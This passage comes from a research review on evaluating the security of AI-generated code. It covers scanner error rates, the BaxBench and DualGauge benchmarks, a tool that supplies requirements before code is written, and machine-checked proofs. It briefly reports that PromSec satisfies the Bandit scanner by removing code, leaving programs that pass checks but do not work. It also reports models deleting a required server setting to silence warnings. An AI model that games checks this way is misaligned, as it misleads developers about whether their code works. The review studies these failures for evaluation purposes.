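The paper's headline finding, that scanners overstate security by 7 to 21 times, comes from dividing the CodeQL row by the fourth row. For SafeCoder, 64.8 ÷ 3.0 is about 21.6. The abstract's figure of 37 to 60% for "secure" outputs that didn't work is a share of all the programs requested, not of the ones a scanner passed. Of the programs the three methods produced, 50 to 60% didn't work.

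Scanners look for dangerous constructions, so they can pass a program that doesn't work. One task asked for a function that reads data from a web request. PromSec's version called `request.get`, which didn't exist on the object it received, so the function crashed. The code contained no injection flaw, and CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all passed it.

PromSec is especially prone to this problem because it rewrites a program until Bandit reports nothing, and removing code is an easy way to achieve that. When Tessa and colleagues reworded the comments in the prompts, more than 70% of PromSec's programs didn't work, yet the share of its programs that passed CodeQL rose to over 99%.

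Some of the failures had nothing to do with security. In one case the model wrote a working script that generated an encryption key, but it didn't put the code inside the function that the tests called. The script failed the tests and so added to the measured gap between the scanners and the tests. (It also printed the private key, which the researchers didn't count against it.)

Excluding the broken programs gives a rough estimate of how much they contribute to the gap. Among programs that worked, 17% of SVEN's, 8% of SafeCoder's and 33% of PromSec's passed the tests. CodeQL passed 84%, 88% and 98.5% of all programs, working or broken. If it passed both kinds at the same rate, it overstated the share of working programs that were secure by a factor of about 3 to 11, which is still a large error but much smaller than the headline figure.

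Tessa and colleagues also proposed a stricter rule, under which a program counts as secure only if both scanners, GPT-4o and the tests all pass it. This rule is less suited to measuring scanners, because a single checker's mistake can make a secure program count as insecure. Suppose four checkers each wrongly reject 10% of good programs, independently. Only 66% of flawless programs would pass all four, and a scanner that correctly passed the rest would appear to have missed flaws in them. The effect could be much larger here because GPT-4o rejected most of the programs. The rule makes more sense for a team deciding whether to release a program, since any objection may be worth checking.

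The published results for the strict rule can't be right as described. A program must pass the tests to pass all four checks, yet the shares reported as passing all four (7.0% for SVEN, 10.2% for SafeCoder and 15.5% for PromSec) are higher than the shares that passed the tests. The SVEN and SafeCoder figures almost match the shares that passed GPT-4o's check, so the researchers may have combined the scanners and GPT-4o but left out the tests.

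### False passes and false fails against human labels

To measure how often a scanner misses real flaws or flags safe code, researchers need to know which programs really have the flaw. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) had reviewers label 1,080 Python programs that GPT-4o had written, criticised and revised. The programs came from ten attempts at each of 108 tasks, and each task targeted one weakness. One reviewer read every program and a second read 108. They agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.94.

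The reviewers found the target weakness in 39% of the programs and judged the other 61% secure. The first three rows below follow from the published results, and the last row is a rough calculation from them.

| | CodeQL | Semgrep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programs passed | 80% | 60% |
| Vulnerable programs passed (false passes) | 66% | 46% |
| Warnings that were wrong | 33% | 48% |
| Secure programs flagged (false fails) | 11% | 32% |

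Semgrep's overall pass rate of 60% was close to the reviewers' 61% only because its errors almost cancelled out. It passed about 190 vulnerable programs and flagged about 210 secure ones. The totals alone would have made Semgrep look accurate. Veracode's 62% pass rate also comes from a scanner, and readers can't tell from it how many errors of each kind the scanner made.

Semgrep alone caught 54% of the vulnerable programs, and adding a second scanner raised that to only about 58%. Both tools caught the same 30% of the programs, so most of the second scanner's detections were duplicates. A team that required a clean result from both would still pass roughly two in five of the vulnerable programs.

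Firouzi and Ghafari report that CodeQL agreed with the reviewers on 61% of programs and Semgrep on 65%. The error rates in the table imply the reverse order, with about 68% for CodeQL and 63% for Semgrep, so the study doesn't settle which scanner is better overall. The false fails are less certain than the false passes because the reviewers labelled only the target weakness, and a warning about a different flaw in the same program might have been correct.

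One of the missed flaws was in code that redirects visitors to another page. The program checked that the address began with the permitted site, `example.com`, but it also accepted `https://example.com@evil.com`. A browser treats everything before the @ sign as a username and goes to `evil.com`. An attacker could therefore send people a link that appears to lead to a trusted site but sends them to a fake login page. Neither scanner flagged the program, and GPT-4o repeatedly offered it as secure. When the researchers mentioned the risk of open redirects, the model found and fixed the problem.

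The reviewers read the code but didn't attack it, so they may have made mistakes too. Le and colleagues instead compared CodeQL with tests that ran the programs. Their benchmark covered 119 tasks in five languages, with code from three GPT-5 models. CodeQL missed 66% of the vulnerable cases, the same share as in Firouzi and Ghafari's study, and flagged 18% of the secure ones. The exact match is partly luck, since the tasks and models differed, but both results suggest that a clean CodeQL scan is weak evidence that code is secure.

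Replacing the scanner with a model that reads the code may not solve the problem. In the same experiment, GPT-5.2 missed only 28% of the vulnerable cases but flagged half of the secure ones. When Le and colleagues instead gave it a record of what each program did when it ran, it missed almost no vulnerable cases and flagged 24% of the secure ones.

### Feeding scanner findings back to the model

Developers can also pass a scanner's warnings back to the model and ask for a fix. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire et al., 2026) tested whether this makes the code more secure or only removes the warnings. Two of its methods interrupt the model when it writes a flagged line, delete the line, show the model the warning and let it continue. Two others have the model repair a finished program, one using Bandit's warnings and the other Semgrep's. The methods were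 tested on two old Qwen2.5 models and the newer, more capable DeepSeek-V4.1-flash.

The most favourable test was RiskyPy, a set of 73 tasks with solutions that scanners tend to flag. For all three models, all four methods increased the share of programs that worked and raised no scanner warnings. The gains ranged from 12 to 48 percentage points, and all were statistically significant.

Lunghi and colleagues then had GPT-5.1 judge whether each program worked and was secure. By this measure, only two of the 12 results improved significantly, both with DeepSeek, by 12 and 14 points. Seven got worse by about 3 to 7 points, but none significantly. DeepSeek also gained 11 points when it criticised and revised its own code without a scanner, so much of its improvement may not have required one.

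The model judge, GPT-5.1, is independent of the scanners but not very reliable. Two experts labelled 50 of the programs and agreed on only 33. GPT-5.1 agreed with one expert on 37 and with the other on 36. Its verdicts seem about as good as an expert's here, but these levels of agreement mostly show how hard it is to decide whether a short program is secure.

Le and colleagues found a similar difference between reported and actual progress when GPT-5.4-mini repaired its own code over five rounds. With CodeQL's warnings as feedback, the share of programs that passed hidden tests for both function and security rose by 6.7 points. With feedback from a model judge that read the code, the improvement was 16 points by the judge's assessment but zero on the hidden tests. Feedback from attacks on the running program raised the share passing the hidden tests by 25.2 points, from 61% to 87%. The attack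 tool is the researchers' own, so outside replication would be valuable.

One reason that scanner feedback achieves so little is that a model can't act on a warning it never receives. Lunghi and colleagues measured how often Semgrep or Bandit flagged the insecure programs among those that worked. They used security tests on SecEvalPlus and live attacks on BaxBench, a set of web back ends covered in "Giving the model the security requirements first". These are the results for DeepSeek without any feedback:

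| Benchmark | Working programs that were insecure | Insecure programs that a scanner flagged | Flagged programs that were insecure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SecEvalPlus | 62.0% | 4.2% | 75.0% |
| BaxBench | 41.0% | 32.4% | 38.6% |
| RiskyPy | 45.5% | 93.8% | 47.6% |

On SecEvalPlus, the scanners flagged no more than 5.6% of the insecure programs from any of the three models. On BaxBench, a flagged application was slightly less likely to be exploitable than the average working one, so the flags did not help identify exploitable applications. The scanners caught nearly all the insecure programs on RiskyPy, but only because they flagged 90% of all the working programs. A scanner's false-pass rate therefore depends heavily on the tasks, and the 66% from the CodeQL studies is not a reliable estimate for other kinds of software.

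Wrong warnings can also lead models to break working programs. Semgrep flags web servers that listen on `0.0.0.0`, meaning they accept connections through any network interface. The BaxBench tasks required this setting so that the tests could reach the server from outside its container. The researchers told the models to put the task first if a warning conflicted with it. The models still removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases where the original program had worked, typically making the server unreachable from outside.

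With one of the feedback methods, successful attacks on DeepSeek's applications fell from 32% to 22%. The share of applications that worked also fell, from 66% to 48%, and the share that both worked and withstood the attacks fell from 39% to 29%. Attackers can't break into a server they can't reach, so an exploit test can wrongly pass broken code, just as a scanner can, unless somebody also checks that the program works.

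The warnings helped most when the fix was a simple substitution. Python's standard XML parser is vulnerable to malicious files, and a safer library can usually replace it with few other changes. Semgrep interrupted DeepSeek over the parser in 99 cases. In 30 of them, the program became secure and still worked, and in only 2 did the change break it. Replacing `eval`, a function that runs text as code, often means redesigning the code around it. DeepSeek fixed 21 of 33 such cases and broke no programs, while the larger Qwen model fixed 2 of 63 and broke 23.

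## Giving the model the security requirements first

Lunghi and colleagues gave models security warnings only after a scanner had flagged their code. A developer can also state the security requirements before the model writes anything, as NIST's SSDF already recommends for human teams. Vanta's sentence about SOC 2 was a minimal version of this, naming a framework and leaving the model to work out the controls.

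Strict security instructions can break a program, so an experiment on this idea has to check that the programs are both working and secure. Two benchmarks check for both.

### BaxBench and DualGauge

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can write a complete back end, the server side of a web application, that works and withstands attack. It combines 28 scenarios, such as a login service, with 14 web frameworks in six programming languages, for 392 tasks in total. Each task gives the model an OpenAPI specification, a formal list of the addresses the server must provide and the data each one accepts. The benchmark then runs functional tests on the finished server and attacks it with exploits that security experts wrote for the scenario. Some exploits send malicious requests from outside, while others look for problems such as plain-text passwords in the application's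 stored data, according to the *BaxBench* website. A program counts as correct and secure only if it passes every functional test and withstands every exploit.

The benchmark has three prompts. One doesn't mention security, one adds a general reminder to follow security best practices, and one names the weaknesses that the exploits will test. Vero and colleagues call the last an unrealistic "oracle", since a developer would rarely know all the weaknesses in advance. They use it to estimate the most that prompting alone could achieve.

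Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, gives the published results for Claude Opus 4.5 as they stood on 4 October 2026. Multiplying the published rates by 392 gives these counts:

| Prompt | Working programs | Working and secure | Secure share of working programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No mention of security | 338 | 220 (56%) | 65% |
| General reminder | 332 | 259 (66%) | 78% |
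| Oracle | 317 | 269 (69%) | 85% |

Opus 4.5 is no longer a leading model, but this is still a big improvement on early 2025, when the best model produced a working and secure program in 38% of tasks. The oracle prompt added 49 working and secure programs but reduced the number of working programs by 21. The general reminder added 39 of those 49 and reduced the number of working programs by only 6. A study of detailed requirements should therefore compare them with a general reminder as well as with no reminder.

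*DualGauge* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses much shorter tasks, typically a function or small program that the prompt describes in plain language. Each of the 307 tasks has its own functional and security tests. An AI agent gets the program running without changing its logic, and a model judge decides whether each attack succeeded.

The output alone doesn't always show whether a program is secure, so the judge also sees the code and a record of which lines ran. For example, if an attacker requests a file outside the permitted folder and the program returns nothing, it may have blocked the request, or it may have tried to open the file and failed only because the file wasn't there. Patir and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on 307 test results. When the judge passed a test, the human label matched about 91% of the time. The judge was less reliable on injection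 attacks, although there were only five or six cases of each type.

DualGauge is also a hard benchmark, because a model that fails one test fails the whole task. None of the ten main models passed all the functional and security tests on more than 15% of tasks in any language. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, reached 24.3% in Python.

### A tool that supplies requirements

Farinha used both benchmarks to evaluate a tool that gives a model security requirements before it writes code. Farinha designed the tool, wrote the security manual it is based on and ran the study alone. No outside expert has reviewed the manual's content. The generated code, the evaluation records and the analysis scripts are public.

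The tool matches words in the task description to groups of requirements, then returns those that apply at a chosen risk level. Farinha used the middle of three levels throughout. Typical requirements are to validate all external input and to show users only generic error messages. The tool returns no code and has no access to the benchmark's tests.

There were three experiments, with one program per task in each condition:

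- On DualGauge, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, wrote programs for 59 Python tasks and consulted the tool itself.
- On BaxBench, the same agent built all 28 scenarios in each of two Python frameworks, FastAPI and Flask.
- In a direct run on BaxBench, Opus 4.5 wrote each FastAPI program in a single reply, without using any tools. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, had consulted the tool beforehand and prepared the requirements for the prompt.

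The tool's answers were 45,000 to 76,000 characters long, and in 41 of the 59 DualGauge sessions Claude Code saved the answer to a file and read only part of it. In the direct run, Sonnet 5.5 kept a median of 18 out of 39 requirements and left out the rest as irrelevant.

The direct run therefore measures the combined effect of the manual and Sonnet's analysis of the task. Farinha didn't have Sonnet write security advice without the manual, so the results can't show how much the manual contributed. The study also left out BaxBench's general reminder.

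### More secure programs on DualGauge, but few that work

| DualGauge, 59 tasks | Without the tool | With the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed all security tests | 26 (44.1%) | 46 (78.0%) |
| Passed all functional tests | 25 (42.4%) | 20 (33.9%) |
| Passed both | 12 (20.3%) | 18 (30.5%) |

The improvement in security is far too large to be due to chance. With the tool, 23 tasks went from failing to passing the security tests, and only 3 went from passing to failing. The agent passed 30 of 34 path traversal tests, up from 16, and all 9 log injection tests, up from none.

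However, only 6 of the 20 additional secure programs also worked. The number of programs that passed every security test but failed a functional test doubled from 14 to 28.

Farinha had named the joint measure, passing both sets of tests, as the main outcome before the final run. Eight tasks improved on it and two got worse. If the tool had no effect, each of these ten tasks would be equally likely to move in either direction. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would then be:

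**p = 2 × (1 + 10 + 45) ÷ 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.109**

Researchers usually ask for a value below 0.05, so the rise from 12 to 18 is encouraging but inconclusive. The rise also depends on a repair to the benchmark's software, which had added a line where Python doesn't allow it, so 22 of the 59 programs written with the tool failed to start. Farinha fixed the fault and retested the programs, which was reasonable because the benchmark had caused the failures. Before the repair, however, the joint score with the tool was 11, one below the score without it.

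Before the repair, the judge passed 44 of the 59 programs on every security test, even though only 37 had started. At least seven programs therefore passed without running, which raises doubts about the judge. Repairing the fault raised the number that passed only to 46, so the verdicts seem to depend heavily on how the code reads.

The judge may have favoured code written with the tool, because 42 of its 59 programs had comments citing the requirements by number and none of the others did. The judge gave such a comment as its reason for a pass in only two of 371 verdicts, but Farinha didn't check the judge's passes for leniency. Some errors favoured code written without the tool. One task asked for a Fibonacci function that guards against endless loops. The version written without the tool ran for 60 seconds on a huge input until the test software stopped it, but the judge passed it.

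Farinha also revised the agent's instructions several times during a day of trial runs, which included 33 of the 59 tasks in the final experiment. Some of the benefit may therefore come from fitting the instructions to those tasks. The absolute scores don't carry over to other setups. Patir and colleagues also tested Claude Code with Opus 4.7 in Python, and it passed both sets of tests on 4.9% of tasks, compared with 20.3% in Farinha's run without the tool. Farinha used a different judge, a sample of the tasks and an instruction to print the complete program at the end, any of which could have raised the score.

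### From 17 of 26 to 18 of 21 on BaxBench

BaxBench avoids the problem of a lenient judge by carrying out real attacks. Each row below covers 28 programs. The last column counts programs for which at least one security test didn't finish.

| Run | Prompt | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working programs | Not fully assessed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct, FastAPI | No mention of security | 26 | 17 | 65% | 5 |
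| Direct, FastAPI | Requirements from the tool | 21 | 18 | 86% | 10 |
| Direct, FastAPI | Oracle | 27 | 23 | 85% | 7 |
| Agent, FastAPI | No mention of security | 23 | 16 | 70% | 6 |
| Agent, FastAPI | Requirements from the tool | 18 | 15 | 83% | 11 |
| Agent, FastAPI | Oracle | 22 | 20 | 91% | 8 |
| Agent, Flask | No mention of security | 24 | 18 | 75% | 5 |
| Agent, Flask | Requirements from the tool | 19 | 16 | 84% | 10 |
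| Agent, Flask | Oracle | 18 | 15 | 83% | 10 |

Farinha's abstract highlights the direct run, in which the secure share of working programs rose from 65% (17 of 26) to 86% (18 of 21), slightly above the oracle's 85%. With the requirements, one more program was both working and secure, but five fewer programs worked.

The share of working programs that are secure can rise without any program becoming safer. If adding the requirements had broken five of the nine insecure working programs and fixed none, the share would have risen from 17 out of 26 (65%) to 17 out of 21 (81%). That would account for most of the reported gain.

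The study has some evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. In 17 scenarios, every security test finished on both the code written with the requirements and the code written without them. In four of these scenarios, an exploit succeeded against the code written without the requirements but not against the code written with them, and the reverse never happened. However, four differences would all go the same way by chance 12.5% of the time.

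BaxBench couldn't fully assess some of the programs, which leaves a lot of doubt about how much giving the model the security requirements helps. Among those it fully assessed, exploits succeeded against 9 of 23 programs generated without the requirements and 3 of 18 generated with them. On the pessimistic assumption that all the others were vulnerable too, the totals would be 14 of 28 without the requirements and 13 of 28 with them, and the apparent advantage would almost disappear.

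Some programs count as secure even though they didn't complete every security test. With the requirements, 18 programs completed every test, but 3 of them were successfully exploited, which leaves 15. The table lists 18 as working and secure, so at least 3 of those had an unfinished test. Without the requirements, at least 3 of the 17 programs listed as working and secure also had one.

Which figure matters more depends on what happens to programs that don't work. A team that tests everything and discards the failures might care most about the secure share, because it would keep 3 exploitable programs out of 21 instead of 9 out of 26. The joint result matters more to a developer who asks once and needs a usable program. It barely changed overall, improving in six scenarios and getting worse in five. In both agent runs, it was slightly lower with the requirements than without them.

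These results don't rule out a benefit from the requirements. Farinha estimates that an experiment with 28 pairs had only about a 14% chance of detecting an improvement as large as the one the oracle prompt produces in BaxBench's published results.

The comparison with the oracle is also imprecise. Farinha fairly concludes only that the study detected no difference in security, but the oracle did better on the joint measure in both FastAPI runs. The study also didn't test a general security reminder. In the published results, 78% of the working programs that Opus 4.5 wrote with that reminder were secure. At that rate, 16 or 17 of 21 programs would be secure, so the tool's advantage over one line of generic advice might be only one or two programs.

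### Strict code that fails the tests

In the direct run, six programs that had worked without the requirements stopped working with them. Two had ordinary bugs. One contained a validator that rejected every valid expression, and the other used a hashing library that wasn't installed. The other four were stricter than the tests expected:

- One refused to start with the 11-character secret key that the benchmark supplies.
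- One required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used `pass1`.
- One rejected a request that didn't state its content type.
- One rejected a login request with an extra field.

The last case shows how strict code can avoid a security test as well as fail a functional one. The specification for the login service lists two fields in a login request, email and password. The requirements in the prompt included rejecting unknown fields. Opus 4.5 did this with the setting `extra="forbid"` and made the program answer any malformed login with error 401, the code for failed authentication.

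The functional test registers two users, each with an email address, a password and a name. It then logs in with the same three fields. The program returns a 401 because of the unexpected name field, so the test reports that a valid login failed. One of the three security tests logs in the same way, so it also receives a 401 and stops before carrying out its attack. As a result, BaxBench can't fully assess the program's security.

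Without the requirements, the program ignored the extra field. It passed the functional tests, and no exploit succeeded against it. In this scenario, adding the requirement broke the program, and BaxBench couldn't fully assess the broken version.

The test is a little carelessly written, but it isn't clearly wrong. OpenAPI allows extra fields unless a specification forbids them, so a login request that includes a name could reasonably be accepted. The prompt's rule of rejecting unknown fields is sensible in general. It is most useful where a program copies whatever it receives into a user's record, because an attacker could then add a field such as `is_admin`. A login request doesn't fill in a record, so here the rule protects very little and can block legitimate logins.

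The password case is different, because almost any security standard would reject `pass1`. To see how much such conflicts mattered, Farinha reran the agent's programs with test values that follow published standards: longer passwords, a longer secret key and card numbers with valid check digits. On FastAPI, the number of working and secure programs written with the requirements rose from 16 to 20, while the number written without them stayed at 17. On Flask, the number written with the requirements rose from 17 to 19, equal to the number written without them.

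Farinha chose these changes after seeing which programs had failed, so a new experiment would need to confirm the improvement. The new test values also made one scenario work in every condition. The tests then showed that all the programs for that scenario stored a secret in plain text, a flaw the old values had hidden.

On DualGauge, 17 of the 23 tasks that became secure failed at least one functional test. Farinha attributes seven of these failures to code that enforced a requirement the test didn't expect. Four others involve details that the task never specified, four involve the test software, and two are bugs in the generated code. One person made these judgments after the run. A published standard supports the generated code in only one of the seven conflicts. Farinha describes the other six as defensible practices, which isn't enough to conclude that the tests were wrong.

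A development team could avoid many of these conflicts by giving the model the tests along with the requirements, or by checking that the two agree. If a company's app already sends an extra field at login, somebody has to change either the app or the rule before the model starts.

### Failing to implement a control and failing to ask for it

A low security score can have two causes. In what Farinha calls a capability failure, the model can't implement a control correctly even when the prompt asks for it. In a specification failure, the model could implement the control, but the prompt didn't ask for it and the model didn't infer that the program needed it. The natural way to tell them apart is to state the requirement in the prompt and see whether the failure goes away.

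One BaxBench scenario tests for regular expressions that take extremely long to process certain inputs, which let an attacker tie up a server with one short message. The tool returned 41 requirements, but none covered this weakness, and the program failed the test both with and without them. It passed when the oracle prompt named the weakness. One success isn't much evidence, but it suggests that the model could write safe code here once it was told about the danger. The validator that rejected every valid expression looks more like a capability failure, since the model wrote an input check but got it wrong.

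A better prompt can fix a specification failure today, but a capability failure needs a better model or a person to correct the code.

Other research supports the idea that models often have security knowledge they don't use. Xu, Wu and colleagues, in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026), gave models warnings about the risks of each task. With these warnings, 94.4% of the C++ code from the small model Qwen3-8B was safe, compared with 14.1% when the warnings concerned randomly chosen weaknesses. In Java, the figures were 95.8% and 66.9%. Both sets of warnings raised the subject of security, so that alone can't explain such a large gap.

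*Specification Before Generation* (2026) makes a similar argument about the instruction files that developers write for coding agents. These files usually describe how a team works, but the paper argues that the prompt lacks a statement of what must be true of the finished code.

But many failures fit neither category well. Patir and colleagues examined ten DualGauge programs that failed because of how they handled input. Nine already contained a defence, such as a length limit or a list of forbidden characters, but it didn't stop the attack in the test. A requirement to "validate external input" would have added nothing in those nine cases, because the model had already written code to do that. A more exact requirement might have helped, just as a password rule is more useful if it specifies the hash function's settings as well as its name.

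In *Broken by Default*, security instructions hardly reduced memory allocation errors. The models also reviewed their own flawed code and detected 70 of 89 vulnerabilities, so they seem to have written many flaws they were able to recognize. However, one model detected all 17 of its own, and a reviewer that labeled all code vulnerable would get the same result.

A model's failure to spot an unstated requirement can also be seen as a capability failure. A competent engineer hashes passwords without being asked. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng et al., 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the much smaller Qwen 3.5 35B on changes to real software projects, looking at tasks where both models produced working code. Qwen's solutions were less secure, and it was less than half as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to plan and test for the security requirements that the tasks left unstated.

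Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen on examples of security planning and testing as well as secure coding. Their best result on BaxBench was 6.9 percentage points above the original model's on the joint measure. Training on secure solutions alone made the model better at writing working code but didn't reliably make the code more secure. Models therefore seem able to learn, at least in part, to work out what a program needs.

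If newer models keep getting better at this, a list of standard requirements will help less. Farinha's experiments used Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, so the effect on current models could already be smaller. But no model can infer facts that appear nowhere in the task or the project, such as which staff at a letting agency may open tenants' passports.

### Tracing requirements to code

Benchmarks like BaxBench record which attacks succeeded, so controls they don't test don't affect the results. Farinha searched the direct run's 84 programs for six such controls. The table shows how many of the 28 programs in each condition contained them.

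| Control | No mention of security | Oracle | Requirements from the tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on request rate or resources | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| General error handler | 0 | 1 | 25 |
| Public API documentation switched off | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Limits on field length | 0 | 9 | 25 |
| Precautions against sensitive or forged log entries | 1 | 7 | 16 |
| Lockout after failed logins | 0 | 0 | 5 |

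The oracle prompt did about as well against the exploits but led to far fewer of these controls, probably because it listed only the weaknesses being tested. This difference in controls is the clearest effect of the tool in the direct run. It also resembles Vanta's result, in which mentioning SOC 2 led models to add controls such as access logging.

Farinha proposes that benchmarks also report the share of applicable requirements that a program satisfies. This is close to the conformance score in the first section, except that somebody must first decide which requirements apply to the task, and each requirement counted as satisfied must be linked to the code that satisfies it. A reviewer could then see whether a control was missing because nobody supplied the requirement or because the model didn't follow it.

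The direct run offers some evidence that models can leave such a trail. Of the 28 programs written with the requirements, 27 had comments citing them by number, for a total of 468 citations. Only four citations used a number that wasn't in the prompt. Fifteen of the requirements each correspond to a single control, and for these Farinha checked whether the control appeared in the same file as the citation. It did for 192 of 202 citations, or 95%.

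Citing a requirement doesn't mean the control works. Farinha acknowledges this, saying that the text search shows "presence, not correctness". A search for a login limit would find one in both versions of Yardeni's Go service, even though simultaneous attempts could get past both limits. The check also covers fewer than half of the 468 citations, and it looks only at the file, so the control could be somewhere other than where the comment says.

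A citation can also overstate what a requirement covers. In the Fibonacci task, the program written with the tool refused any input above 100,000 and cited a requirement whose title concerns controlled failure and error messages that reveal nothing. The limit is a good idea, but the title doesn't mention one. The limit came from the model, which then cited the closest requirement. An auditor who trusted the citation would wrongly think the manual required the limit.

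The measure also depends on a complete list of applicable requirements. In the scenario with the slow regular expression, a program could satisfy all 41 requirements, score 100% and still let an attacker tie up the server. The login program would earn credit for rejecting unknown fields even though it turned away valid users. Conformance is therefore most useful alongside functional tests and attacks. Farinha recommends reporting it with security tests.

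### The registered follow-up

Farinha has designed a larger test of this measure as a registered report, meaning that reviewers assess the plan before the researcher collects the results. The International Conference on Software Maintenance and Evolution accepted it in principle in 2026. The study will compare giving the model no requirements, requirements found by searching for those similar to the task, and a complete set selected by fixed rules.

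For each task, the study will first list the applicable requirements from published standards. It will then record which of them the model received, which the code cites and which the code satisfies. Outside tools will check the requirements that pattern matching can verify, and experts who don't know which condition produced the code will check the rest. This would answer much of the objection about citations, although an expert who only reads the code can still miss a flaw that an attack would reveal.

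The list of requirements will depend partly on another of Farinha's projects. *AppSec Core* (Farinha, 2026) describes a model of application security with 75 objectives and links them to laws, standards and catalogues of weaknesses. One person made the links, and no independent expert has reviewed them. Farinha checked them using pairs of items that the SSDF treats as related. Both items led to the same main objective in 42.8% of pairs, compared with 8.7% when Farinha shuffled the items. The links are clearly better than chance, but two careful people might still produce different lists for the same task, and a program's score would change with the list.

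Farinha also corrects an earlier claim in *AppSec Core*. Previous papers had reported agreement of 97% to 100% between a set of automatic links and outside references, but shuffled pairs scored almost as high on the same measure. This shows how easily a loose definition of agreement can produce a high score.

The follow-up appears to have no results yet. In *AppSec Core Ontology Research v1.0.1* (2026), Farinha lists it only as a registered design. The October paper says the system for scoring the programs hasn't been built, and *AppSec Core*, published in November, repeats the October results without adding new ones. The plan also leaves attacks on the code to other work, so even a clear result wouldn't show whether programs that satisfy more of the requirements are harder to break into.

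## Machine-checked proofs and AI-run attacks as evidence

Conformance scores and scanner results depend on a list of requirements or known flaws that someone has compiled. A mathematical proof can rule out one kind of failure on every input it covers, and a successful attack shows that a system can be broken, whatever its score. Language models have recently made both much easier to produce.

### What a proof covers

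Formal verification means proving that a program has a stated property. Somebody writes a model of the program and the machine it runs on in a formal language, writes a specification of the property in the same language, and proves that the model meets the specification. A proof checker such as Rocq or Lean then checks every step of the proof.

Suppose a function copies *n* bytes into a 64-byte buffer only after checking that *n* is at most 64. We can prove that it never writes past the end of the buffer. The copy fills positions 0 to *n* − 1, and *n* is at most 64, so the last position it can reach is 63, which is inside the buffer. This argument works for any *n*, so nobody has to test each value.

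Tests can't cover every input the way a machine-checked proof can. A function that reads just four bytes has 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible inputs, and 100 million random tests would cover about 2% of them.

The obstacle to machine-checked proofs of software has been the labour they require. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) puts the work of verifying it at 20 person-years.

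### Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic and its partner Theorem had Claude write proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All of them are in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes software, running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it fails. Each fuzz test is a small program that passes its input to part of a library.

According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the project automatically converted these existing tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that the test programs would not fail on any input up to 64 MB. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, too many for anyone to read. Rocq checks them, so a human reviewer can concentrate on the specification and the model.

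Claude can't prove that a program never fails if it sometimes does, so attempting a proof also exposes bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat. These fixes may be the most useful result for most people, since they help anyone who installs them, whether or not the proof applies to their computer.

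The proofs themselves apply under narrow conditions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property as a normal exit, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code to stop it if something is wrong). Each condition leaves something out:

| Condition | What the proof doesn't cover |
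| --- | --- |
| The program starts from one of 239 fuzz-test entry points | Parts of the library that those tests never call |
| It runs in a single thread | Faults that occur when two threads use the same data at once |
| The input is under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| It is compiled for RISC-V, a family of processors | Versions compiled for other processors |
| The processor and Linux behave as modelled | Hardware faults and errors in the model |
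| The property is a normal exit | Wrong answers, leaked data and missing permission checks |

Suppose the letting agency's upload service uses one of these libraries to read tenants' documents. No document under 64 MB could make the library overwrite memory if it runs on a RISC-V machine and is called through an entry point that the proof covers, which rules out a serious type of attack. But the agency's server probably has an x86 processor, so its copy of the library is a different compiled program that the proof doesn't directly cover. If the agency installed the library before Claude fixed a bug in it, its copy may still have that bug. Even a perfect library wouldn't stop one tenant from downloading another's passport, because the check that would prevent this is missing from the agency's own code.

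Researchers are already working on the processor problem. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux. Zellic, a security firm, believes it is the first published proof of its kind. x86 is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. Both projects work on compiled code, so a compiler bug can't undermine the result.

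The restriction to a normal exit is harder to remove. A missing permission check is a logic bug, meaning that the program breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic could apply the rule "don't crash" to 123 libraries because it is sensible for almost any library. A rule such as "only the tenant and the office staff may open this file" is specific to one application, and somebody has to write it down before anyone can prove that the code follows it.

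### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker can't verify that a specification matches its author's intent. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which a language model had to translate into Lean the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 45, since 3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 3ˣ. The model's translation made *x* a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the translated statement is vacuously true and trivial to prove. Similarly, a theorem that no user who is both logged in and logged out can open a tenant's passport would be true but useless, because no such user exists.

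The description of the program can be wrong too. Tolmach and Klaus, whose firm works in formal verification, cite a test in which researchers asked Claude to write such a description for part of etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers. Claude essentially reproduced the one in the appendix of the paper that introduced the underlying algorithm. The result passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored almost 100% for syntax and about 46% for matching the real program.

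Anthropic's project avoided much of this danger by working on the compiled programs, not on Claude's account of them, and by taking its specifications from existing tests. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) took another sensible precaution by keeping the models and specifications under human control while AI agents wrote proofs for parts of a decompression library over 1,595 sessions. Their results still hold only if the code that calls each function meets certain preconditions.

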